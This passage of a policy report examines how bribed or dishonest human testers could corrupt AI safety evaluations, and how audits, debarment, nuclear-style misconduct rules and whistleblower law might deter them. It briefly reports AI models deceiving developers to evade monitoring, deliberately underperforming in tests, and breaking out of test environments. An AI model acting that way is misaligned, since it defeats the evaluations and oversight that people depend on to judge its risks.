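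In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a much better rule, which would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests and results for a third party to repeat the testing. Later amendments replaced much of the text with provisions modelled on California's, apparently removing this duty. The amended law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

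A developer might not have to report a falsified test as an incident. The July bill's definition covers unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control of a model, and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It does not list deception by a person. The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also counted "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as an incident. That might have included the release of a dangerous model without the safeguards it needed, but the July bill omits the phrase.

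Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of dangerous systems, has a similar gap. Broadband Breakfast reports that it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". That wording excludes incidents during tests, although a corrupted test may cause a later incident outside testing.

Adding evaluation records to these rules would be fairly easy. The July bill would have the Commerce Department write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the department could require developers to control who can change a score, just as they would have to control who can change a model's weights. The focus on weights seems to be an oversight. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus on regulating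 frontier AI through published safety frameworks. Legislators who agree on that approach have mostly concentrated on whether companies follow their own rules, and much less on whether the test results used to apply those rules are true.

### How independent auditors would have to be

The July bill provides for two outside checks. A large frontier developer (revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years) would hire an auditor every year to check that it was following its safety framework. A very large one (revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years) would also need an IVO to assess whether the framework and its safeguards were good enough. Illinois will require only the first check. *United States*, Tam's summary of the new state and federal rules, describes the Illinois audits as compliance audits.

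A compliance audit would expose the contractor only if the auditor read some of the transcripts. An auditor who checked that the developer had run its test, compared the score with the 25% limit and applied the right safeguards would find nothing wrong. The developer could make the audit more useful by promising in its framework that a second person would re-mark a sample of every important test, because the auditor would then have to check that this had happened.

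The strictest independence rules in the July bill apply to compliance auditors. A developer could not hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other, and could not make any payment depend on the audit's result. The bill doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a joint business group like Anthropic and Accenture's would count. The bill would allow ordinary fees and repeat business.

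The audit report would have to list everyone who worked on it and disclose any conflicts of interest they had. The developer would have to publish a copy "with appropriate redactions". If the published copy included the names, a briber would know whom to approach for the next audit. Congress could avoid this by requiring the list to go only to the regulator.

For IVOs, the bill leaves most of the detail to the Commerce Department, which would have 180 days to write the rules. An IVO would have to report its funding sources, audit its own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest, and show that it was independent "from the artificial intelligence industry". The senior person who signed each report would have to certify that the IVO had no conflicts of interest, as defined by the regulations. The bill does not prohibit a developer from paying an IVO according to its findings, although the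 regulations could.

A test of independence from the AI industry would cover a developer that paid for a lenient assessment or a rival that paid for a harsh one. It would miss a trader who bets on release dates or a foreign intelligence service, because neither is part of the industry. An IVO could pass the test even if a trader had paid one of its staff $50,000. To close this gap, the regulations would have to define a conflict of interest as any undisclosed benefit from someone who gains from the result. They could also ban staff from accepting gifts and from betting on the models they assess.

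Under the bill, a subcontractor that performed part of an assessment for an IVO would have to meet the same obligations on conflicts and qualifications, and the IVO would stay responsible for the work. Markers supplied to an IVO by a data company would therefore work under the IVO's rules, but the bill would impose no conflict rules on the company if it supplied the same markers to a developer.

In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the decision to leave so much open. King argues that the bill can adapt as models and testing methods change because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. This is persuasive for testing methods, which do go out of date, but less so for a ban on secret payments to testers, because advances in AI are unlikely to make such payments acceptable.

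### What a corrupt auditor would lose

The bill would bar an IVO from knowingly making a material misstatement or omission in a report, but it attaches no fine to this rule. Its fines for breaking the verification rules apply only to developers, while an IVO that broke those rules could lose its licence. The person who took the money would not need a licence, so the bill would not penalise them directly.

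An IVO could also lose its licence without doing anything dishonest. The regulations would have to require revocation if a model the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. An IVO that relied on the contractor's false score of 20% and approved the developer's safeguards would not have spotted the problem, so it could lose its licence because of a bribe paid to someone at another company. A deceived developer, by contrast, would not have broken the ban on false statements.

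This gives IVOs a strong reason to check raw answers instead of trusting a developer's summary. They would have the right to see the developer's unredacted records and interview its staff, and the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings. But if there were only two or three IVOs, the department might hesitate to close one. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, to report each year on how many IVOs there were and whether they were independent.

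Victims would have less power over an IVO than the regulator would. If a catastrophic risk from a model caused losses, a licensed IVO that had assessed the model would be immune from claims in federal and state courts. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The victim also could not obtain the IVO's documents until the judge had ruled on any early motion to dismiss, and so would have to describe the misconduct before seeing documents that might prove it.

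A company that suffered $2 billion of property damage could not sue the IVO at all, even if an IVO employee had sold the result for $50,000. On a plain reading, the immunity covers the organisation but not the employee it was supposed to supervise, so the company could still sue that employee. Some protection is reasonable, since few organisations would assess frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt them. An exception for falsified results would still be sensible, because an honest IVO would have little to fear from it.

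### How the bills could reach the marker indirectly

General criminal law would still apply to all of these people. The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as transparency and auditing. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that similar wording in the June draft could displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. But the July bill preserves state laws that don't single out AI developers, so California could still prosecute the contractor and the trader for commercial bribery. Trahan's November revision would also let states keep stricter AI rules.

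The bill would add a federal route to prosecution. Under the July text, an IVO would send each assessment report to the Commerce Department at least every six months, and large developers would normally send the department a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months. If the false score of 20% reached one of those documents, federal prosecutors could charge the contractor under the law against false statements to the government, provided they could prove that the contractor had wilfully caused the statement.

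The MONITOR Act might make an even more serious charge possible. Senator Adam Schiff announced the bill on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a licensing system in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and IVOs would do the checking. If release required federal approval, the trader in the invented case would be paying for a false score to get it. The 20-year law against falsifying records requires intent to influence a federal matter, and a prosecutor might then be able to prove that intent, at least against the trader and perhaps against a contractor who knew the plan.

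Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. A trader who wanted a false result from them would have to bribe a federal official, and the separate bribery law for officials would apply. Federal ethics rules also generally bar officials from accepting gifts worth more than $20 from people with an interest in their work, so no new gift rule would be needed. Company staff could still falsify internal results, but the government's tests would provide a second score for comparison.

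Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three current bills and the only one with sponsors from both parties, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and describes the bill as a minimum standard that states could build on.

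The July bill creates one new crime. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone who wilfully broke the order, or induced someone else to break it, could go to prison for up to ten years. An order could allow a model back into use once particular safeguards were in place. A tester who took money to report that the safeguards worked, knowing they didn't, might be inducing the developer to break the order. Such a case would be rare, but the penalty shows that the drafters were willing to punish individuals.

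Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require executives to sign safety certifications every three months under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The proposal is a framework and has not yet been introduced as a bill. An executive who believed a false score would not be guilty of perjury, and the person who marked the evaluation would not have to sign anything. Still, signing would give executives a personal reason to ask how their staff had checked the scores.

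### Should a deceived company pay?

The main argument for putting the duty on the company is that the company can prevent tampering. A developer decides how many people mark a test, who can edit the results and how long to keep the transcripts. It can also pay a fine that a contractor could not.

Company duties can also deter the contractor without the threat of a personal penalty. Re-marking 20 of the 200 answers has an 89% chance of finding a false mark. If finding one always exposed the bribe, a contractor with $60,000 to lose would want more than about $53,400 (0.89 × $60,000), so the trader's $50,000 would no longer be enough. A rule requiring developers to re-mark samples could therefore have prevented this bribe.

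Whether a developer would bother to re-mark answers depends partly on the size of the fine. Suppose someone falsifies one test in 1,000 and regulators discover one in ten of those. If the fine is $1 million, the developer's expected cost is $100 per test (0.001 × 0.1 × $1 million). Re-marking 20 answers at $50 each costs $1,000, so the fine alone would not justify it. If the fine is $1 million a day and the false score stands for 30 days, the expected cost rises to $3,000. Re-marking would then be worth doing, because it would avoid about 89% of that, or $2,670. The July bill's daily fines are therefore a much stronger incentive than a single fine of the same amount, if they apply to a company that didn't know about the tampering.

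That proviso is also the main objection. The developer in the invented case has already lost $5 million, and a fine would punish it for being the victim of a crime. A fine might be fair for a developer that checked nothing, but one that re-marked a sample and was unlucky, which would happen 11% of the time, has done what anyone could reasonably ask. California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith handles both cases fairly well, and the July bill would excuse both developers because it requires knowledge.

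Heavy fines could also encourage secrecy. A developer that discovered the bribe after 30 days might face a fine of up to $30 million if it reported the tampering, but no fine if it quietly dismissed the contractor. A court could choose a lower amount, but the developer would have to report before knowing whether it would. A better rule would make falsification of an important test a reportable incident and sharply reduce the fine for a developer that reported it promptly. The July bill's channel for the public to report critical safety incidents would not help a colleague who noticed the tampering, because the bill's list of such incidents doesn't include tampering. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill more broadly for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

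Industry groups object to the audits. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the June draft's auditing and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Theft is a better reason than bribery to limit auditors' access, because auditors who cannot change a score add little risk of tampering. The July bill lets developers impose security rules on auditors.

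Even a well-designed duty on companies would miss some insiders, such as one who falsifies a score to win a personal bet although the company has taken every reasonable precaution. A short clause could make it an offence for anyone to knowingly falsify the results or records of an evaluation that the law requires. Prosecutors would not have to show who had paid, whether the employer had agreed, or whether the accused owed the developer a duty of loyalty. They would still have to prove that the results or records were false and that the accused knew it, so the clause would work best alongside a duty to keep the evaluation transcripts.

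## How do other industries punish people who sell test results?

American drug companies, audit firms and nuclear plants already work under rules that can bar people from the industry for corrupting a test or an inspection. Insiders in all three have leaked secrets, falsified results or taken gifts, and official records describe what happened to them.

### Drug reviewers who took gifts

A generic drug is a copy of an existing medicine. Its maker can file an abbreviated application that relies on the original's approval, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly checks the copy's chemistry and whether the body absorbs it in the same way. In the late 1980s, some FDA officials accepted bribes for quick approvals, and manufacturers admitted to deliberately defrauding the agency, according to The Scientist's *Biotech's Baddies*. Mylan, a competing manufacturer, helped to expose them.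 It suspected that reviewers were favouring its rivals and hired private detectives, whose findings a congressional committee took up.

Some of the gifts were small. Walter Kletch, an FDA chemist, accepted two $500 gift certificates from the president of a company whose applications he was reviewing, and exchanged them for cash. He pleaded guilty to receiving an unlawful gratuity and was sentenced in September 1989. Kletch said the president gave him the certificates because they were friends and denied doing anything improper in return, but the offence covers any gift made because of an official's work, whatever the official then does. David Brancato, another review chemist, also pleaded guilty to taking gratuities (FDA, 1994).

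The generic drug scandal led to 22 convictions of drug companies, 70 convictions of industry and FDA staff, and $50 million in fines, according to Lachman Consultants' *Who'da Thunk?* (2014). Congress responded with the *Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992*, which created debarment, a legal ban on working in the industry. Anyone convicted of a federal felony connected with the approval or regulation of a drug may never again provide services "in any capacity" to a company with an approved or pending drug application. A court has read this to include a job in the company's cafeteria. For state felonies and lesser federal crimes, the FDA can impose a ban of up to five years. It can also ban a senior manager who knew of a colleague's crime and did not report it.

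The ban works because employers have to help enforce it. The FDA publishes a list of debarred people, and every company that applies for drug approval must certify that it did not and will not use any of them in connection with the application. A company that knowingly employs a debarred person faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and the person faces one of up to $250,000. The FDA must also withdraw approval of a generic drug if someone obtained that approval through bribery or fraud.

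Kletch argued that a ban would punish him twice for the same crime, and that it would do so under a law Congress passed after he committed that crime. The FDA's *Walter S. Kletch; Denial of Hearing; Final Debarment Order* (1994) rejected both arguments because it held that debarment protects the public and is not a punishment. The order barred him from a whole industry over gifts worth $1,000.

Congress allowed the FDA to shorten a permanent debarment to as little as one year if the debarred person gives prosecutors substantial assistance. One former executive had his 1993 debarment lifted because he had gone undercover for the Justice Department, according to the Pink Sheet's *Former Generic Industry Exec Who Went Undercover For DOJ No Longer Debarred*. An AI law could usefully copy this, since a marker who cooperates may be the only witness against the person who paid.

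The FDA has mostly debarred individuals, and its current list of debarred firms is empty. By November 2025 it had issued 150 debarments connected with drug applications, according to Lachman Consultants' *Debarments Continue* (2025), and about 70 of them stemmed from the original scandal.

If Congress passed a similar law for AI, the contractor in the invented case would face a permanent ban after a federal conviction for honest-services fraud. A felony conviction under California's commercial bribery law would allow a ban of up to five years. The ban would matter far more to a biosecurity specialist than to a crowd worker, who could earn about as much by labelling photographs.

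The main thing missing for AI is an authority that every developer has to apply to. A drug company cannot sell its product without the FDA's approval, so it cannot avoid filing the certificate. A US AI developer needs no approval to release a model, so it has no application to attach a certificate to. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would offer a partial substitute. It would require compliance auditors to list everyone who worked on each report, and Congress could require a certificate with that list.

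Withdrawing a corruptly obtained approval would also work less well for AI. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. A trader who bet on the release date would already have collected the winnings.

Drug regulators can also tell more easily whether a result is correct, because a laboratory can retest the same tablets by an accepted method. AI evaluators have not even agreed on how to treat refusals. Debarment would therefore suit a marker who broke a written marking guide better than an analyst who chose a convenient method.

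The 1992 law also requires the FDA to record who reviewed the chemistry and absorption data for each generic drug, and to publish the names after approval. Outsiders can then notice if one reviewer keeps approving the same company's products. AI developers might hesitate to adopt this rule, which has the same drawback as publishing the names in the FRONTIER Act's audit reports. The drawback is bigger if the same few people test every new model.

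### Secret inspection lists at KPMG

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a sample of accounting firms' audits of US public companies, and keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections it found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. Senior people at KPMG then tried to improve the results by learning in advance which audits the PCAOB would choose. *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sets out facts that KPMG admitted.

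The rewards described in the order were jobs rather than cash payments. In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on its inspections, and he brought confidential files with him on a hard drive. He later testified that David Middendorf, who ran audit quality at KPMG, told him the week he joined to remember where his pay cheque came from. Sweet was urging KPMG to hire his friend Cynthia Holder, who still worked at the PCAOB. She sent him a confidential document on the day he asked for it, and KPMG offered her a job two months later.

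A third official, Jeffrey Wada, stayed at the PCAOB. In March 2016 he learned that he had missed a promotion, and that month he phoned Holder and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients that the regulator planned to inspect. KPMG had already issued its reports on those audits, but the rules allowed 45 days to assemble the files, so it still had time to edit them. KPMG staff reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and suggested revisions.

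The results improved so much that one of the partners involved worried about how to explain a relapse if the leaks stopped. KPMG had repeatedly been criticized for how it checked banks' provisions for bad loans, but in 2016 the inspectors made no comments on the general part of those provisions and picked out two of the audits as examples to learn from. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks and found deficiencies in this area in six. Ten banks is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that the advance warning helped KPMG considerably.

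The PCAOB learned of the leak from KPMG itself. In February 2017 Wada passed on a list of 47 planned inspections, and Sweet warned a partner whose audit was on it. The partner then suspected that KPMG had obtained confidential information. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which reported the matter to the regulator.

KPMG paid $50 million and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls. The penalty also covered cheating on the firm's own training exams. Some auditors lowered the pass mark by changing a number in the exam's web link, and some passed with fewer than 25% of their answers correct, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Twenty-eight of them changed the pass mark at least four times. Evaluation staff at an AI developer could cheat in the same way if they can edit the threshold for a dangerous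 result.

The criminal case against the individuals collapsed. In March 2019 a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free on bail while they appealed. The fraud counts required prosecutors to show that the inspection lists were property. In December 2022 the federal appeals court in New York decided in another case that a health agency's confidential information about forthcoming regulations was not property under the wire fraud law, relying on the Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Kelly*.

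The government conceded the point in July 2023. Graham's *Motion Information Statement* (2023), filed by one of the prosecutors, explains that the lists had value only in the exercise of regulatory power. The appeals court sent the case back for dismissal that December, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). The other defendants also had their convictions overturned. Holder's were the last, in March 2024, when the judge also threw out her conviction for conspiring to defraud the SEC, although the property ruling did not affect that charge, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*.

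Other penalties did not depend on the definition of property. The SEC barred all six defendants from appearing before it, and most of them lost or gave up their accounting licences, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024). The PCAOB (2022) fined Scott Marcello, KPMG's former head of audit, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved. The SEC's rules let it bar an accountant for lacking integrity or for unethical conduct, even without a conviction. Under the generic-drug law, by contrast, the FDA must lift a debarment if a court reverses the conviction behind it, so a similar ban based on the KPMG executives' convictions would have ended when those convictions did.

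Afterward, the PCAOB tightened access to its data and set up an internal ethics tip line, and KPMG moved its internal inspectors out of the audit practice. KPMG also began locking its electronic files within two business days of issuing a report, instead of 45 days. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule now by locking a test's transcripts and marks as soon as the evaluation team reports a score.

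The case also shows why nobody on the evaluation team should know which tests an auditor plans to repeat. An insider who saw the list in advance could tamper only with the other tests, and the re-runs would not reveal the tampering.

Fraud law might not protect such a list if it belonged to a government testing institute. The institute's plans would be valuable mainly for its official work, as the PCAOB's were, so an American official who leaked them without taking a bribe might escape a wire fraud charge. Fraud law gives stronger protection to a private developer's plans and unpublished scores because they are confidential business information.

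An auditor can lose their licence to practise for misconduct even if prosecutors fail to convict them. AI testing has no equivalent licence, so anyone may grade a safety evaluation, and no professional body can bar a person from grading again after misconduct.

### Personal liability at nuclear plants

In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was concerned that a plant could sack someone for wilful misconduct and that the person could find other nuclear work without the new employer knowing. Contractors and suppliers had also put plants in breach of its rules, according to the NRC's *Deliberate Misconduct Rule and Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness* (2014). So in 1991 the NRC adopted a rule against deliberate misconduct that applies to people as well as companies.

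The rule, in the *Deliberate misconduct* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers a plant's employees, its contractors and subcontractors, and their employees. They may not deliberately give the NRC, the plant, or one of the plant's contractors information that they know to be incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC. They also may not deliberately do anything that puts the plant in breach of its obligations, or would have if nobody had caught it.

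The NRC can respond with a fine or a ban, and it publishes the names of people under restriction. Several of its cases concern falsified tests:

- Martin Ramos, who worked for the inspection company Mistras, falsified certificates showing that test equipment used at nuclear plants had been calibrated. His criminal conviction included a two-year ban from NRC-licensed work, so the NRC took no further action in 2024, according to its *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals*.
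- A worker named Hodges submitted radiation surveys of the Hatch plant in Georgia without entering the areas concerned. He had copied the figures from earlier surveys, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found.
- Brandon Neff, a contract supervisor at a plant in Washington state, received a three-year ban in 2012 for deliberately providing incomplete or inaccurate information, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

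The NRC's accounts mention no bribes, and the rule does not require one. A similar rule for AI would close several gaps in bribery law by covering insiders who bet for themselves and managers who order lenient marking, as well as the contractor in the invented case. A marker who had made 20 honest mistakes would not break the rule. An analyst who openly left refusals out of a score probably wouldn't either, but one who secretly dropped unfavourable runs would have submitted incomplete information. The rule would not cover the trader, because it applies only to people who work for a plant or supply it.

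The NRC has had trouble enforcing its rule because the rule requires actual knowledge. In January 2006 it banned David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, from the industry for five years over misleading information the plant had given it. A jury then convicted him of making false statements. The judge had told the jurors that they could convict if Geisen knew the statements were false or had deliberately avoided finding out, and they did not specify which they had found. The agency therefore could not rely on the verdict, and its own proceedings cleared him even though they used a lower standard of proof than the criminal trial.

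In 2014 the NRC proposed adding deliberate ignorance to its rule, but the text in force in June 2026 still dated from 1998. The generic-drug law, by contrast, defines knowledge to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. An AI rule should probably include deliberate ignorance, or the head of a testing firm could avoid liability by never looking at a suspiciously generous marker's work. Including reckless disregard is riskier, because it might cover a hurried marker.

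A separate set of rules, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, determines who may work unsupervised. It covers people inside a plant and those who could affect its safety remotely by computer. Employers must confirm each person's identity, ask previous employers about them, and review their credit history, criminal record and psychological health. They must repeat the credit and criminal checks at least every five years, or every three for the most sensitive jobs. Staff have to report their own arrests and any worrying behaviour by colleagues. Managers must re-approve the list of people allowed into each vital area at least every 31 days.

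Plants also share the results. Someone who loses access at one plant cannot enter the protected areas of another, even with an escort, until they pass a full new check. If a plant learns something damaging about a worker who also has access elsewhere, it must tell the other plant the same day. Workers who lose access have a right to know why, to add information and to have someone impartial review the decision, but they stay out in the meantime.

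A shared record like this could make dismissal an effective deterrent. The earlier estimate that the contractor had $60,000 at stake included future earnings in the field. If the data company dismissed the contractor quietly and a competitor hired them the next month, they might lose only $5,000. At a 20% chance of detection, the smallest tempting bribe would then fall from $12,000 to $1,000.

A shared record is useful only if employers know whom they are hiring. Someone who marks answers through a crowd-work platform may be abroad, and the developer may never learn their name. A debarred marker could then get around a ban by opening a new account. Developers would therefore have to adopt the nuclear industry's identity check first, and it would cost less than the credit and psychological checks.

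The whole system is expensive, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants to loosen parts of it. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes replacing some detailed security rules, including some on access authorisation, with broader performance goals. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and spent-fuel storage, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how future savings are discounted. The consultation closed in July, and the NRC has apparently not adopted a final rule. For AI, full nuclear-style vetting would make sense only for the few people who can change a result that a model's release depends on.

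### An offence for AI testers

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to make tampering with an AI evaluation an offence for individuals, or to debar AI testers. Proposals for new crimes target companies and products instead, and none of the following would cover a marker who takes a bribe. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* argues that damages alone are not enough. In March 2026 the House of Lords approved amendments that would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. Another UK bill would ban the development of superintelligent AI, with fines or prison for violations, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

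Legislators who wanted a clause against falsified evaluations could take most of the wording from the nuclear rule, including its coverage of contractors and their staff. A second provision could cover anyone who pays or persuades a tester to submit a false result, so that the trader would also be liable. The most sensible penalty for an ordinary marker would be a ban of a few years after a fair hearing, as in the nuclear industry, with a permanent ban only after a serious criminal conviction. A ban that did not depend on a conviction would stay in force even if a legal reversal ended the prosecution, as happened in the KPMG cases.

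Existing institutions could adopt some of these measures, but others would need new ones:

| Measure | Where it exists | What AI testing would need |
|---|---|---|
| Locking test records within days | KPMG | Only a decision by the developer |
| Identity checks for everyone who can change a result | Nuclear plants | Cooperation from data companies |
| Personal duty not to submit false results | Nuclear plants and their suppliers | Legislation and an agency to enforce it |
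| Shared record of people who have lost access | Nuclear plants | Someone to run it, and a right of appeal |
| Certificate that no banned person took part | Drug applications | A filing that developers cannot avoid |
| Fines for supervisors who fail to act | Accounting | A regulator with power over individuals |

Even a well-drafted offence would be hard to prove if the test itself was weak. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, points out that METR had only limited information about OpenAI's o3 when it tested the model, and that its set-up could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance by the model. If a score from such a test turned out to be far too low, a defence lawyer could blame the model, the tester's limited access or the method. A prosecutor would have a stronger case with transcripts locked on the day of the test and a marking guide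 that left little room for judgement.

Developers and data companies could quickly set up a shared list of dismissed markers without waiting for legislation, but nobody outside the companies would check who was on it or why. People on the list would therefore need the same right as in the nuclear industry to see the reasons and get an impartial review. If a developer could end someone's career in AI testing just by adding their name, honest people would have a good reason to avoid the work.

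## How can these rules avoid punishing whistleblowers?

A developer could also use many of the measures that catch bribed testers to target whistleblowers, insiders who disclose suspected danger or wrongdoing to people able to act on it. Both groups may talk to outsiders in private and receive something of value from them. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026, in which nobody has publicly alleged a bribe, shows how little the public may learn about why a company dismissed someone.

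### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A month earlier The Information, a technology news site, had reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their chats on the messaging app Signal to disappear, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A week later the company dismissed them in separate meetings held at the same time.

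OpenAI says the three researchers it dismissed broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), it described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR, whose story KJZZ carried, that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the misconduct was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

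The researchers say they never received a written explanation and that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. He says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says the company faulted her for opening an executive's email. She told Financial Express that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that IT staff had not removed that access when she asked, and that she told the executive as soon as she opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it objected to.

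Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". All three had pressed the company to keep its models' reasoning readable, and they deny being The Information's source. Ryan Greenblatt, then a safety researcher at Redwood Research, also denies being the source. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing on the secret.

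Neither side disputes the dismissals, the leak inquiry, Korbak's role with METR or the use of Signal. The public still doesn't know what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, who received it, who spoke to The Information, or whether the researchers' criticism influenced the decision to dismiss them. OpenAI has not accused any of them of taking money or altering a test.

The evidence doesn't settle who is right. A real leak prompted the investigation, which supports OpenAI's account, but the company gave the three researchers differing explanations and has published no proof. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* notes that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons to deny it, so the denial does little to reassure the remaining staff. But OpenAI's silence about the details is only weak evidence of retaliation, because a company with good reasons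 for a dismissal may have legal and practical grounds for keeping them private, as thezvi acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

### Why staff may go outside

Staff have less reason to contact outsiders if their managers act on warnings. Two OpenAI employees told executives that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. They said the company added no security measures in response, according to DT Next, which carried the New York Times' September report. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments. Nobody has shown that better monitoring would have prevented this, but the employees had warned about the relevant weakness.

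Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) found that staff had raised some of these security concerns internally before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. According to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, employees with access to the company's source code could see technical details of projects unrelated to their own work, and some feared that a foreign government could obtain those details.

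Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the Times that the company had internal channels for reporting safety issues and recognised "a need to move faster". OpenAI also says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled code repositories and has strengthened its defences against insiders. One source told reporters that a senior executive had moved a quarter of the engineers in one division to security work in August. So the company eventually acted on some of the older concerns, but an employee who sees a dangerous test in progress may not be able to wait years for a response.

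### Whom the law protects

An employee whose manager ignores a warning could go to a regulator, an outside evaluator or a journalist. The law generally protects employees who go to a regulator much better than those who go to an evaluator or a journalist.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | People protected | Reports protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | To the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers or colleagues able to investigate |
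| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Employees covered by the law | Similar to California's |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in the Senate | Current and former employees and independent contractors | To regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers or colleagues able to act |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Since split into separate bills | Employees of AI companies | Lawful reports of breaches of federal AI laws |
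| EU Whistleblower Directive | Applies to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, former staff and job applicants | Internally or to authorities; to the public in limited circumstances |

SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against a covered employee who reports a reasonable belief that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the developer has broken the law's other rules. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and tell its directors about the reports every quarter. An evaluator who noticed that someone had falsified a score could use this channel. Contractors can't rely on SB 53's protection, and California's general whistleblower law, which covers all employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a manager,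 doesn't normally protect independent contractors either.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that California and Illinois both require developers to tell staff about their rights and provide an anonymous reporting channel, while the June federal draft required neither. The draft's protection also depended on a breach of federal AI law, so it probably would not have covered an employee who reported a dangerous but lawful test. As the advocacy group ARI complained, the July text of the FRONTIER Act gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

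The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is much broader. It would protect people who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of federal law committed while developing or using AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. It would protect a colleague who reported a reasonable suspicion that a trader had bribed the contractor, since honest-services fraud is a federal crime. The bill would also override any contract that waived these rights.

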